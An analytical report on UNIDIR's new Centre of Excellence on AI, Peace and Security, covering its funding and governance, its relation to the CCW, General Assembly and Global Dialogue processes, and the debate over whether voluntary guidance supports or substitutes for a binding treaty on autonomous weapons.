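# UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI and the UN Processes on Military AI: Support or Substitute?

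## What the Centre is and where it sits in the UN

The Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security (the Centre) is a platform for research, discussion and training in Geneva. It belongs to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the United Nations. UNIDIR launched the Centre on 17 June 2026. Its main subject is military AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and command. It also covers some related issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

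Governments discuss aspects of AI in three UN processes. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with protocols that ban or limit particular weapons, hold talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI as a whole. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), which excludes military uses. The Centre works alongside all three processes but has no vote in them.

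Supporters of bodies like this expect them to help governments understand the technology well enough to agree on rules for it. Others worry that governments will use guidelines, training and declarations as a substitute for agreeing on rules. That worry applies to voluntary work in general and is older than the Centre.

### A research institute inside the UN

UNIDIR grew out of a French proposal at the General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament. According to a United Nations account of its history, it opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of the UN's training institute, and in 1982 the Assembly made it autonomous and gave it a board of trustees. The 1982 resolution also provided for funding through "voluntary contributions from States and public and private organizations", according to a United Nations paper, so private money is not new at UNIDIR. Its statute took effect on 1 January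 1985.

According to UNIDIR's account of its governance, the UN Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the trustees, who issue general directives, oversee the finances and review the yearly work plan. The international lawyer Robin Geiss has been Director since April 2021. The fifteen trustees are diplomats, former officials and academics, and they include nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council. In *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), the General Assembly described UNIDIR as a "stand-alone, autonomous institution". In practice, a government that dislikes a UNIDIR study can complain or stop funding the institute, but it can't vote the study down.

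The same arrangement keeps UNIDIR out of rule-making. A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it, first through a delegation authorised to speak for its government and later, usually, by ratifying the text. UNIDIR has no member states or delegations, and its staff cannot commit a government to anything. It can advise the people who have that authority, and has served as technical adviser to a group of government experts that reviews the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their arms imports and exports. UNIDIR's research on small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to widen the Register, but the decision was up to governments.

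### The launch and the work of the Centre

On the morning of 17 June 2026, UNIDIR, Switzerland and Pakistan held a briefing on the Centre at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva. The programme (UNIDIR, 2026) listed an adviser from the Swiss foreign ministry and a Pakistani diplomat as speakers on the Centre's expected role and value. The formal launch was at a reception that evening. The invitation (UNIDIR, 2026) listed remarks by the Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel and by some of the Centre's "founding partners", who were unnamed. Many of the diplomats UNIDIR wanted to reach were already in Geneva, because the informal exchanges, a three-day UN meeting on military AI, ended that day and UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) opened the next morning.

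Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, so it is unlikely to sponsor anything meant to prevent a treaty. But co-hosting a breakfast briefing is weak evidence of what a government wants from the Centre, and Switzerland and Pakistan may well want different things.

The Centre's work has three "pillars": knowledge, dialogue and action. Giacomo Persi Paoli, then head of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, explained them in UNIDIR's launch-day interview, *A new home for AI governance* (2026). Under knowledge, staff do research for policymakers. The first topics include AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), how AI affects cyber and biological threats, and proliferation risks. Dialogue means meetings among governments, companies, academics, civil society and international organisations, and Persi Paoli wanted more contact with industry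 in particular. Action covers tools, guidance and training. He announced early products including guidance for national strategies on AI and defence, and a lexicon of AI security terms.

UNIDIR divides the Centre's subject matter into three areas:

- AI in the military domain, which includes command and control, autonomous weapons, the way people and machines work together, and compliance with international law;
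- AI and global security, which takes in peace operations, crisis management, cyber operations, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and efforts against their spread;
- governance issues that cut across both, such as civilian technology with military uses, testing, technical standards, transparency, data and human rights.

This remit is much broader than that of any of the three UN processes. UNIDIR cites this breadth as one reason for having the Centre. It argues that no single forum covers the security effects of AI completely and continuously, and it presents the Centre as a permanent place to continue the discussion between summits and UN meetings.

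Much of the work existed before the launch. UNIDIR now lists its yearly AI conference, which began in 2025, under the Centre, along with an online policy database, an industry roundtable called RAISE and a set of guidelines for companies. All eight members of the Centre's team belong to the Security and Technology Programme, and one also belongs to another programme. Persi Paoli described the Centre as bringing several years of work into one framework. It is hard to tell how many new staff or how much new money came with the new name.

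UNIDIR leads and manages the Centre. An advisory council provides expert input, and a consultative body, the Forum, is open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society. Companies in the Forum can argue their case, but under this design they have no other say in what the Centre publishes. Geiss provides overall direction, and Francesca Bosco, the acting head of the Security and Technology Programme, is listed first among the Centre's team. In November 2026, UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on the Centre's progress and activities in its first six months.

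### Who pays, and what the money can influence

UNIDIR's yearly accounts show in detail who pays for the institute, but they contain no separate budget for the Centre and do not show which donor paid for it. According to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, while spending came to $13.6 million. The UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000, or 6 per cent of revenue, most of which covers the posts of the Director and the Executive Officer. Nearly all the remaining revenue came from voluntary contributions.

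UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The European Union gave $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, together more than a third of all voluntary contributions. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $900,000 and $1 million. The United States gave about $150,000, Russia $100,000 and China $20,000. Pakistan, the other co-host of the launch-day briefing, gave $5,000.

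Microsoft, the only company in the list, gave $250,000 in 2025, a little over 2 per cent of voluntary contributions, and another $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026. It is also a partner in some of the work that is now part of the Centre. Abowitz and Afina (2025), in *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence*, present the RAISE roundtable as a partnership between UNIDIR and Microsoft. UNIDIR and Microsoft also co-hosted a session at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an intergovernmental meeting outside the UN. The session's themes included trust-building, data practices and the human element, according to UNIDIR's *RAISE*. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to armed forces, has therefore helped to run a roundtable at an institute that writes guidelines for such companies. The accounts do not show which activity Microsoft's money paid for.

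The Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva gave a larger sum, $1.2 million, in the first quarter of 2026. Only the European Union gave more that quarter. UNIDIR's accounts do not state the purpose of the payment, so they do not show whether it was connected to the permanent platform that UNIDIR opened in Geneva shortly afterwards.

If donors compromise the Centre's independence, the most likely route is earmarking, the practice of giving money for a set purpose. In 2025, 44 per cent of donor revenue was tightly earmarked, 49 per cent was tied more loosely to a programme, and 7 per cent was free for UNIDIR to use as it saw fit. A donor that prefers guidelines to treaties can fund work on guidelines, which could influence which questions are studied even if every finding is honest. The General Assembly evidently sees some risk, since its 2024 resolution urged states to loosen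 or drop their earmarks for the sake of UNIDIR's "independence, impartiality and the quality of its work".

There are also reasons not to overstate the importance of the money. Each donor provides less than a fifth of the voluntary contributions, and the donors disagree about military AI. Russia, the United States, China and the European Union all help to fund UNIDIR, so it would find it hard to serve any one of them openly without losing the others' support. The Director's salary does not depend on a donor. UNIDIR does not need Microsoft's small share to survive, though $250,000 could matter a good deal to a single project.

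The pressure may grow, however. On cautious assumptions, UNIDIR expects revenue of $10.2 million in 2027 against expenses of $14.4 million. Its funding goals include raising more money from "selected industry partners", as well as governments and philanthropic organisations, to rely less on any single source. More company money would reduce the risk from losing a large government donor, but it would also give the firms that build military AI a larger part in choosing what the Centre works on. The accounts contain no sign that a donor has changed a result, but accounts would not reveal this.

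### Binding rules, voluntary measures and their subject

Binding rules, such as treaties and CCW protocols, create legal obligations for the states that join them. For example, a state that has joined the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers breaks international law if it uses such a laser against soldiers' eyes. Voluntary measures, which include political declarations, norms, guidelines and training, create no legal obligation.

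UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary guideline for companies. A company that ignores it breaks no law, and UNIDIR has no power to inspect or punish anyone. The guideline could still be useful if, for example, a defence ministry copied parts of it into its contracts, because its suppliers would then have to comply. But the ministry could drop those terms later, and other governments would have no legal ground to object.

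There is no special treaty on military AI, but the existing law of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, applies to an attack whatever technology is used. The dispute is over whether states also need new binding rules, and for which uses.

The difference between autonomous weapons and military AI matters here. If a program sorts drone footage and suggests targets, but an officer decides whether to attack, the program is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. If the same software picks a target and fires with no further human action, it is part of an autonomous weapon. Not all autonomous weapons use AI, since some older ship-defence guns can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by fixed rules, without anything engineers would now call AI.

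For years, governments at the UN discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons (UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems"). UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) calls them "an important yet narrow field of application". Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out most military AI, including programs that suggest targets to an officer. A government could also adopt excellent guidance on testing and data for all its military AI without settling whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

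### Three UN processes and their powers

The CCW talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which consists of government delegations and is open to all parties to the treaty. Other states, the Red Cross, campaign groups and research institutes can attend as observers. The group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation formally objects. In September 2026 it adopted a "set of elements", a non-binding text on a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. To turn the text into law within the CCW, the parties would have to agree on a protocol by consensus, and the protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

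All 193 UN member states each have one vote in the General Assembly. Resolutions on military AI go first to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and decides by simple majority. The full Assembly then votes, and the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", including recommendations on peace and security. The resolution that approved UNIDIR's statute, the General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984), passed by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the one opponent could have blocked it. Assembly resolutions on military AI are only recommendations. The Assembly can also call a treaty conference or adopt the text of a treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on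 military AI in late 2024. A later one, resolution 80/58, led to the informal exchanges of June 2026, at which governments gave their views but adopted no rules.

The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss how to govern AI. It met in Geneva a few weeks after the Centre's launch. Its meetings end with a summary by the co-chairs, without a vote or a negotiated treaty text. The Assembly limited the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so delegates have no mandate to propose rules there for AI in targeting.

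| Body | Who takes part | What it can decide | How it decides | Can it produce binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW, including the expert group | Parties to the treaty; others observe | Recommendations in the expert group; protocols at the level of the parties | Consensus | Yes, for states that join a protocol |
| General Assembly, including the First Committee | All UN member states | Recommendations; the start of treaty negotiations; the text of a treaty | Majority vote, with two-thirds on important questions | Not by a resolution alone; a treaty binds the states that join it |
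| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | No rules; the co-chairs write a summary | No vote | No |
| The Centre | UNIDIR staff, with advice from the council and the Forum | Its own research, events, training and guidance | UNIDIR's management decides | No |

UNIDIR says the Centre should "complement — not duplicate" existing initiatives. In the launch interview, Geiss said the goal was better coordination, stronger capacity and more informed dialogue, not "a single, unified framework". A treaty did not come up in the interview. On the Centre's page, however, Geiss also asks whether "we" are going to let machines target and kill humans, a question on which only states can make law.

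The Centre has no power to adopt rules, so it cannot formally replace a body that does. It could still substitute in practice for the rules that the UN processes have yet to produce, if governments pointed to its guidance and training as their answer on military AI while the negotiations made little progress. Governments could also use the same guidance to support the negotiations, by settling points on which they had been stuck.

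## The case that the Centre supports the UN talks

Most of the public case for the Centre comes from Robin Geiss and Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR. They argue that governments discuss AI and security in too many separate places, that these discussions stop and start, and that many governments lack the experts to follow them. A permanent institute could maintain knowledge and contacts between meetings, and it would not need a vote to do so. But this would help the talks only if ignorance and poor contact are among the things holding them back, since research and training can do little about a government that understands a proposal and opposes it.

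### Why UNIDIR wanted a permanent body

Geiss said in UNIDIR's launch interview that specialists in arms control, human rights, development and digital policy all work on AI but seldom connect their work. Officials then lack a full picture when they have to act on questions that cross these fields.

Outsiders describe the situation similarly. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments have given military AI increasing attention since 2023 in the General Assembly, the Security Council and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, refers to a "patchwork of existing initiatives".

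If there are already too many forums, though, adding another seems odd. UNIDIR's interviewer put roughly this point to Persi Paoli, who replied that most AI initiatives deal with innovation, economic growth, digital policy or human rights, and relatively few with peace and security. Persi Paoli added that many of the best methods for testing AI, managing its risks and holding people accountable are emerging outside security, so someone has to bring them in. For example, a defence ministry that buys software to sort drone footage might learn a lot from how hospitals test software that reads scans, but its officials probably don't know the people who do that testing. The need to bring in such methods seems a better reason for the Centre than the shortage of security forums, because the expert group, the informal exchanges and the REAIM summits already deal with military uses.

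UNIDIR also promises continuity "between time-limited policy processes". UN groups generally work under mandates that lapse unless governments renew them, and the informal exchanges lasted only three days. Organisers can also postpone summits, as SIPRI records they did with the third REAIM summit. Diplomats usually leave a posting after a few years and take what they have learned with them.

UNIDIR's work on cybersecurity suggests what a standing institute can add to a temporary group. In a UN working group on the subject that ran from 2021 to 2025, governments agreed on a directory of officials whom states can contact about cyber incidents, and UNIDIR helped them test it. According to UNIDIR, its staff helped the group's chair design and run the directory's first simulation exercise, which involved more than 130 contacts from some 80 states, and later hosted a follow-up event.

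The argument about expertise applies mainly to smaller states. On the Centre's page, UNIDIR commits to lowering barriers to participation for developing and emerging economies, and its statute already tasks it with helping all states negotiate on an equal footing. A large defence ministry can send engineers and lawyers to Geneva, but a small mission may have one diplomat covering AI and several other subjects, who can hardly judge alone whether a proposed test of human control would work in practice. This matters in the expert group because any delegation can block a text. A delegate who understands the wording may be more willing to accept it, but may also find more to object to.

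Geiss's views on treaties help explain why UNIDIR puts so much weight on dialogue. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that Geiss, in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. Geiss still saw broad agreement among countries that the law of war applies to AI weapons, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define, and hoped that the United States and China would take it up.

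The lecture, as Yang reported it, was not about the Centre. But if a convention is out of reach for now, it makes sense to keep experts and diplomats in contact and to work out what the shared principles require in practice. Geiss was speaking of military AI as a whole, while the expert group's talks cover only autonomous weapons. Those talks could succeed even if Geiss is right about the broader convention.

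### What "complement" means here

UNIDIR lists four ways in which the Centre is meant to complement existing initiatives without duplicating them:

- it provides continuity between processes that have an end date;
- it links military, security and governance perspectives;
- it makes it easier for developing and emerging economies to take part;
- it helps governments and others to move from principles towards "operational solutions".

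The Centre can't duplicate a negotiation, but it could duplicate research, training and conferences that other organisations offer. UNIDIR's response is mostly that it is a permanent body inside the UN and deals with governments that may not talk to each other elsewhere. These are real advantages for convening meetings, but they don't guarantee that a particular study or course fills a gap.

Moving from principles to practice is the most ambitious item on the list. If governments agree that humans must keep control over the use of force, someone then has to work out what an operator must know, how much time the operator needs, and how a buyer can test the system. The Centre could prepare such material for negotiators, who might use it in a treaty. Armed forces could also use it without a treaty, and UNIDIR's description fits either use.

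### Who has backed the Centre by name

Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted the pre-launch briefing, but their reasons are harder to establish than UNIDIR's. UNIDIR scheduled seven minutes in total for Reto Wollenmann, of the Swiss foreign ministry, and Husham Ahmed, of Pakistan's mission in Geneva. The programme includes UNIDIR's argument about sustaining momentum between summits and UN processes, but not the text of the two diplomats' remarks.

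The same is true of the evening reception, where Fasel and some founding partners were due to speak. The invitation, in UNIDIR's (2026) own words, describes the Centre as a source of "continuity and coherence". Switzerland has an interest in keeping AI diplomacy in Geneva, and Pakistan may value help for countries with few specialists, but these are guesses. They clearly support the launch, but it is unclear whether they agree with each step of UNIDIR's argument.

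There is little independent praise for the Centre by name. *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*, from the digital policy news service Digital Watch, includes a favourable comment that demand for continuity, expertise and coordination is growing, and that the Centre could particularly help countries with limited resources. The comment appeared before the launch, so it is a forecast, and it closely follows UNIDIR's own reasoning.

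In a 2025 statement to the First Committee, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called UNIDIR's role in policy research and dialogue "indispensable" and also praised its support for negotiations. But the Centre did not yet exist, and the statement was about UNIDIR in general. It is unclear whether any government has since named the Centre in the First Committee or at the CCW.

Geiss has also pointed to funding as a sign of wide support. He said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, though he may have meant funding for UNIDIR as a whole rather than for the Centre.

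### Consultations, a road map and two conferences

UNIDIR has worked on military AI for longer than the Centre has. According to UNIDIR (2026), it has advised successive host governments of the REAIM summits, including the Netherlands. In 2025 it held regional consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East to prepare for the third summit, which met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. These consultations fit the argument about continuity, since they kept regional discussions going while governments waited for the postponed summit.

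The results of the consultations are less clear. In its annual report, UNIDIR names the regions but not the participants, and gives no findings. At the summit, UNIDIR led discussions on how to put principles for responsible AI into operation. The summit's outcome document identified this as a priority, but UNIDIR does not claim to have put it there. The REAIM summits are also outside the UN, so even a clear success there would help the three UN processes only indirectly.

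In July 2025 UNIDIR published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy road map. It followed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which, as UNIDIR noted, recognised a wide range of military applications. The road map gave governments a starting point as their discussions moved beyond autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's later account of its AI projects (2026) lists the road map but names no government that has adopted any of its recommendations.

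UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva in March 2025. According to UNIDIR, more than 500 people attended and another 6,000 followed online, making it the institute's best-attended event to that date. The conference received more than 245 abstracts from contributors of 53 nationalities. It took place before the deadline for governments and others to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI under resolution 79/239, and UNIDIR reports that it gave participants a place to hone their responses.

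The conference is probably the clearest link between UNIDIR's AI work and a UN process, because there was a specific document to contribute to and still time to do so. UNIDIR goes further and describes the conference as a channel for "substantive input" into governance initiatives, but it doesn't identify a submission that changed as a result.

The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, came straight after three days of informal exchanges between delegations. UNIDIR presented this as a chance to connect wider policy discussions with the UN's ongoing work. But the conference came too late to inform what delegations said in those exchanges. It could only help them with later steps, such as the First Committee's session in the autumn.

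UNIDIR's programme shows the range of people it can bring together. The first day was about technology, including bias, testing and AI agents, and the second was about governance. Diplomats from Russia, Brazil and Egypt discussed how to govern military AI at several levels, and ambassadors from France, South Korea and China discussed the roles of different groups. One session, with speakers from Tsinghua University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered possible norms between the United States and China. Other talks covered small island states, Kenya's experience with national strategies, and Africa's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. Palantir, a US software company that works for armed forces, gave a demonstration, and staff from the arms makers Helsing and Kongsberg joined a panel with Microsoft and the UN human rights office.

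The list is good evidence that UNIDIR can bring together groups that may rarely meet. It is weaker evidence that UNIDIR helps a particular negotiation. The programme listed no US diplomat, and no session title mentioned autonomous weapons, although the expert group was due to finish work on its text that year. One stated theme was the UN's role in advancing "soft-law measures", meaning norms without legal force. The conference page includes a recording and an agenda, but no agreed findings for delegates to take into the next UN meeting.

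### The Centre's first six months

Since the Centre is the umbrella for all of UNIDIR's work on AI, it is difficult to separate what it has added from what UNIDIR would have done anyway. The work since the launch includes:

- the June conference, which UNIDIR had prepared with a series of webinars and policy notes;
- the Women in AI Fellowship, a yearly course for women diplomats that is older than the Centre and that UNIDIR (2026) presents as a response to the under-representation of women in international security processes;
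- UNIDIR's *Entangled Frontiers* (2026), a July publication on the combined use of quantum technology and AI in defence;
- UNIDIR's *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics* (2026), an October publication on a dialogue among religious traditions and what it could contribute to multilateral discussions;
- consultations in October with defence companies, software developers and investors on UNIDIR's voluntary framework for industry;
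- an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which UNIDIR also announced in October;
- a French-language event on principles for new military technologies, which UNIDIR's *Intelligence artificielle, éthique et sécurité internationale* (2026) announced in late November.

UNIDIR announced an event to mark the Centre's first six months and invite people to take part in the Centre's work. A full account of its results would be more useful now, though six months is early to expect one.

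The Centre's work on armed groups supports the claim that it does not duplicate the UN processes. ABC News reported Geiss's warning that such groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise their logistics. None of the three UN processes focuses mainly on this, so the Centre can study it without repeating their work. Its industry consultations may also fill a gap, because companies decide how a system behaves long before diplomats learn about it.

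The Forum has had a slower start. UNIDIR invited people to join it at the June briefing and planned to launch it on 22 October. The Associated Press called it the first international forum for the main players to tackle the issue. This is an overstatement, since the REAIM summits and UNIDIR's own RAISE roundtable had already brought governments, companies and researchers together. The Associated Press also described Geiss as vague about what the initiative would do. If the Forum meets regularly and its members stay in touch between UN sessions, it will be the most direct test of the argument about continuity.

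### Whether any of this has changed the talks

To show that its AI papers, courses and conferences supported a negotiation, UNIDIR would need evidence that they changed a negotiating text or a state's position. Examples would be a delegation that proposed wording from a UNIDIR study, or a government that dropped an objection after a workshop. The annual report's paragraphs on AI and UNIDIR's published descriptions of the Centre and its conferences contain no such evidence.

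The figures they do contain measure reach. In 2025, UNIDIR received more than 250 applications from 90 states for the Women in AI Fellowship, an increase of 150 per cent. It also briefed an informal meeting of Security Council members on AI that year. Its AI and cyber policy portals together drew more than 60,000 views. The applications are good evidence that governments' own staff want training, which supports the argument about missing expertise. Former fellows who went on to speak for their countries in the expert group would link the training directly to the talks, but the number of applicants can't show whether any have done so.

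There are fair reasons for the lack of evidence. Diplomats rarely credit the study or course behind a proposal. The Centre had existed for only about three months when the expert group adopted its set of elements, after years of talks, so it had little chance to affect that text. On military AI more broadly, governments had only begun to exchange views and had no draft treaty to amend. These reasons are a weaker excuse for UNIDIR itself, which researched autonomous weapons for years before the Centre's launch and says this work informs the CCW talks.

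In the same annual report, UNIDIR also traces its influence in other fields. It states that its research informed the creation of a reporting mechanism for a global framework on managing ammunition, and that a 2025 conference statement on explosive weapons in towns and cities echoed its recommendations on collecting data. The conference statement belongs to a political declaration, so it is an example of influence on voluntary measures.

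The best precedent for the Centre's supporters is UNIDIR's work on the Nairobi Protocol, a treaty that commits its member states in East Africa and the Great Lakes region to control small arms. UNIDIR and the regional body responsible for the protocol began the first assessment of how states were carrying it out. Their survey led to proposed amendments to the treaty's binding rules, and the member states are due to consider the amendments in 2027.

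## The case that voluntary work can take the place of binding rules

The members of the Nairobi Protocol already have a treaty to amend, but there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Many of those who want one think governments have discussed the subject for long enough. They include Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in 2012; Human Rights Watch; the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a peace organisation that reports on the CCW talks; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Austria is one of the leading governments on their side.

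Neither they nor anyone else appears to have criticised the Centre by name. It is less than six months old, so they may have had no reason to comment on it. Their argument is about voluntary measures and open-ended discussion in general, and applying it to the Centre would be a new claim that needs its own evidence.

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, and limits will be harder to agree on once the weapons are widespread.
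2. Voluntary measures bind nobody, so a government or company can drop them when they become inconvenient.
3. Each new forum or guideline lets reluctant governments show that they are active without accepting any limits.

Campaigners say outright that the weapons are in use and that only law is an adequate response. They also complain about endless talks in the CCW. But they have mostly not made the same criticism of guidelines or research institutes, so that part of the argument extends their views.

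### Weapons already in use

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, says armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The ICRC says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that such weapons are "already a reality", and it expects the risks to be far harder to contain once they are widely deployed.

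Dawn's *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had tracked about 200 autonomous weapon systems across Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa by May 2025. The institute also counted some 3,000 Russian Veter drones that can find and attack targets by themselves. But an operator may still control such a drone, so the figures don't show how often a machine has chosen a target alone.

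The ICRC (2026) is more precise in a legal position paper, stating that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often with a person supervising. It is concerned that they are starting to relax these limits. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. Yet ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a news report on the appeal, notes that neither the UN nor the ICRC had confirmed any use on the battlefield. This appears to conflict with the ICRC's position paper, unless the news report refers only to newer weapons or to weapons that target people.

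The claim is solid for weapons that shoot at missiles and ships, but less certain for weapons that attack people. That uncertainty probably helps the case for acting now, since it should be easier to ban a weapon before armies rely on it. The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers as an example.

Stop Killer Robots also points to reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. Human Rights Watch notes in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza. These examples add urgency, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover programs that only suggest targets to an officer. There is no draft treaty on this wider use of AI, so voluntary guidance could not displace one.

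### Limits that can disappear

Stop Killer Robots has argued for years that only law will work. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls a binding instrument "the only effective way" to start addressing the problem. Dawn (2025) quoted Laura Nolan, one of its campaigners, on part of the reason: "We do not generally trust industries to self-regulate".

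A dispute in early 2026, which Varella (2026) recounts for WILPF in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, gave treaty supporters an example. The US Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms, which forbid the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Hours later, its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Varella concludes that states need binding rules that spell out what human control means, and cites five academics who argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands.

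OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department changed its policy and no law required human control, the clause would not forbid anything. A treaty could close this gap, but only if the United States joined it. According to Varella, the US delegation at the expert group's March session would not accept even the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

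UNIDIR's voluntary framework for industry has the same weakness. A company that followed it closely would have had no more legal protection against this kind of pressure than one that ignored it.

### Activity without commitment

In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots told governments that further discussion to reach greater consensus at the CCW "is not enough". It wanted them to settle their remaining differences in negotiations, with a one-year time limit. It also warned them not to let states "who prefer eroding norms to building them" waste their work.

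Some governments have shown similar impatience. At the March session, Belgium warned delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and said their work had to have a real-world effect. Pakistan objected that some delegations were rejecting new safeguards because the wording was not already in the law of war, and it wanted states to ask instead whether the safeguards could deal with present-day problems.

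These complaints are about the expert group, where governments are at least drafting a text. They apply to voluntary measures only if guidance could make a treaty less likely. It might do so by making a treaty politically easier to refuse. A government that opposes a treaty when nothing else is on offer has to defend doing nothing. If there are also summits, courses and guidelines, it can take part in them and present this as its policy. Voluntary forums might also take up time that small missions could otherwise spend on the expert group.

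Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that AI came up in more intergovernmental forums in 2025 and that talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York. Austria and other treaty supporters promoted the New York talks through General Assembly resolutions. They evidently thought another forum would increase the pressure for a treaty, so a new forum is not always a way to avoid one.

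UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) show how the argument might apply to the Centre's kind of work. UNIDIR published them on 19 October, about a month before the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties were to decide what to do with the expert group's text. The guidelines cover technical, legal and political questions that a state should consider when planning its use of AI in defence. A government could cite a strategy written with their help as proof of responsible conduct, or use the process of writing it to work out what it wants from a treaty. No government is known to have done either.

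### The rules that treaty supporters want

The loss from replacing a treaty with voluntary measures depends on what the treaty would contain. The ICRC proposes to prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapons, those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

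The expert group's draft already contained a version of the rule on unpredictable weapons. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes wording for two missing provisions. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects that police forces would be tempted to use these weapons and that armed groups would obtain them.

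The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of their current use, which can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target.

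Human Rights Watch has similar aims. In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked delegations to keep the draft's provisions on human control. These included a responsible chain of command, limits on time, area and number of attacks, a rule that only a human may change the weapon's targets, and a way to switch the weapon off. Docherty also wanted a ban on systems that target people and references to human rights law, but said these could wait for the negotiations.

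Stop Killer Robots likewise wants a ban on anti-personnel systems and rules to ensure meaningful human control over all others. It cares more about starting negotiations than about which forum hosts them. WILPF seeks a treaty that both prohibits and regulates. Austria has joined many of the same calls for a treaty, though governments in this group do not all want the same prohibitions.

The text that the expert group adopted in September falls short of these demands. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version has no references to ethical considerations or to design and development. It also lost its references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC had described as essential a few weeks earlier.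 Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A 3 December post on the ICRC's blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), again argues for a ban on anti-personnel weapons.

Voluntary guidance could do part of what these groups want. An army has its own reasons to test its weapons in realistic conditions, train its officers and keep records of how a system behaves, and it can do so without waiting for other countries. It has much less reason to give up anti-personnel autonomous weapons if its rivals may keep them. The substitution argument is therefore strongest for the prohibitions.

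### What treaty supporters do with voluntary forums

The same organisations take part in voluntary work. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for the informal exchanges of June 2026, and Stop Killer Robots made a statement there. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI supports "legal and other norms" alongside the treaty the campaign seeks.

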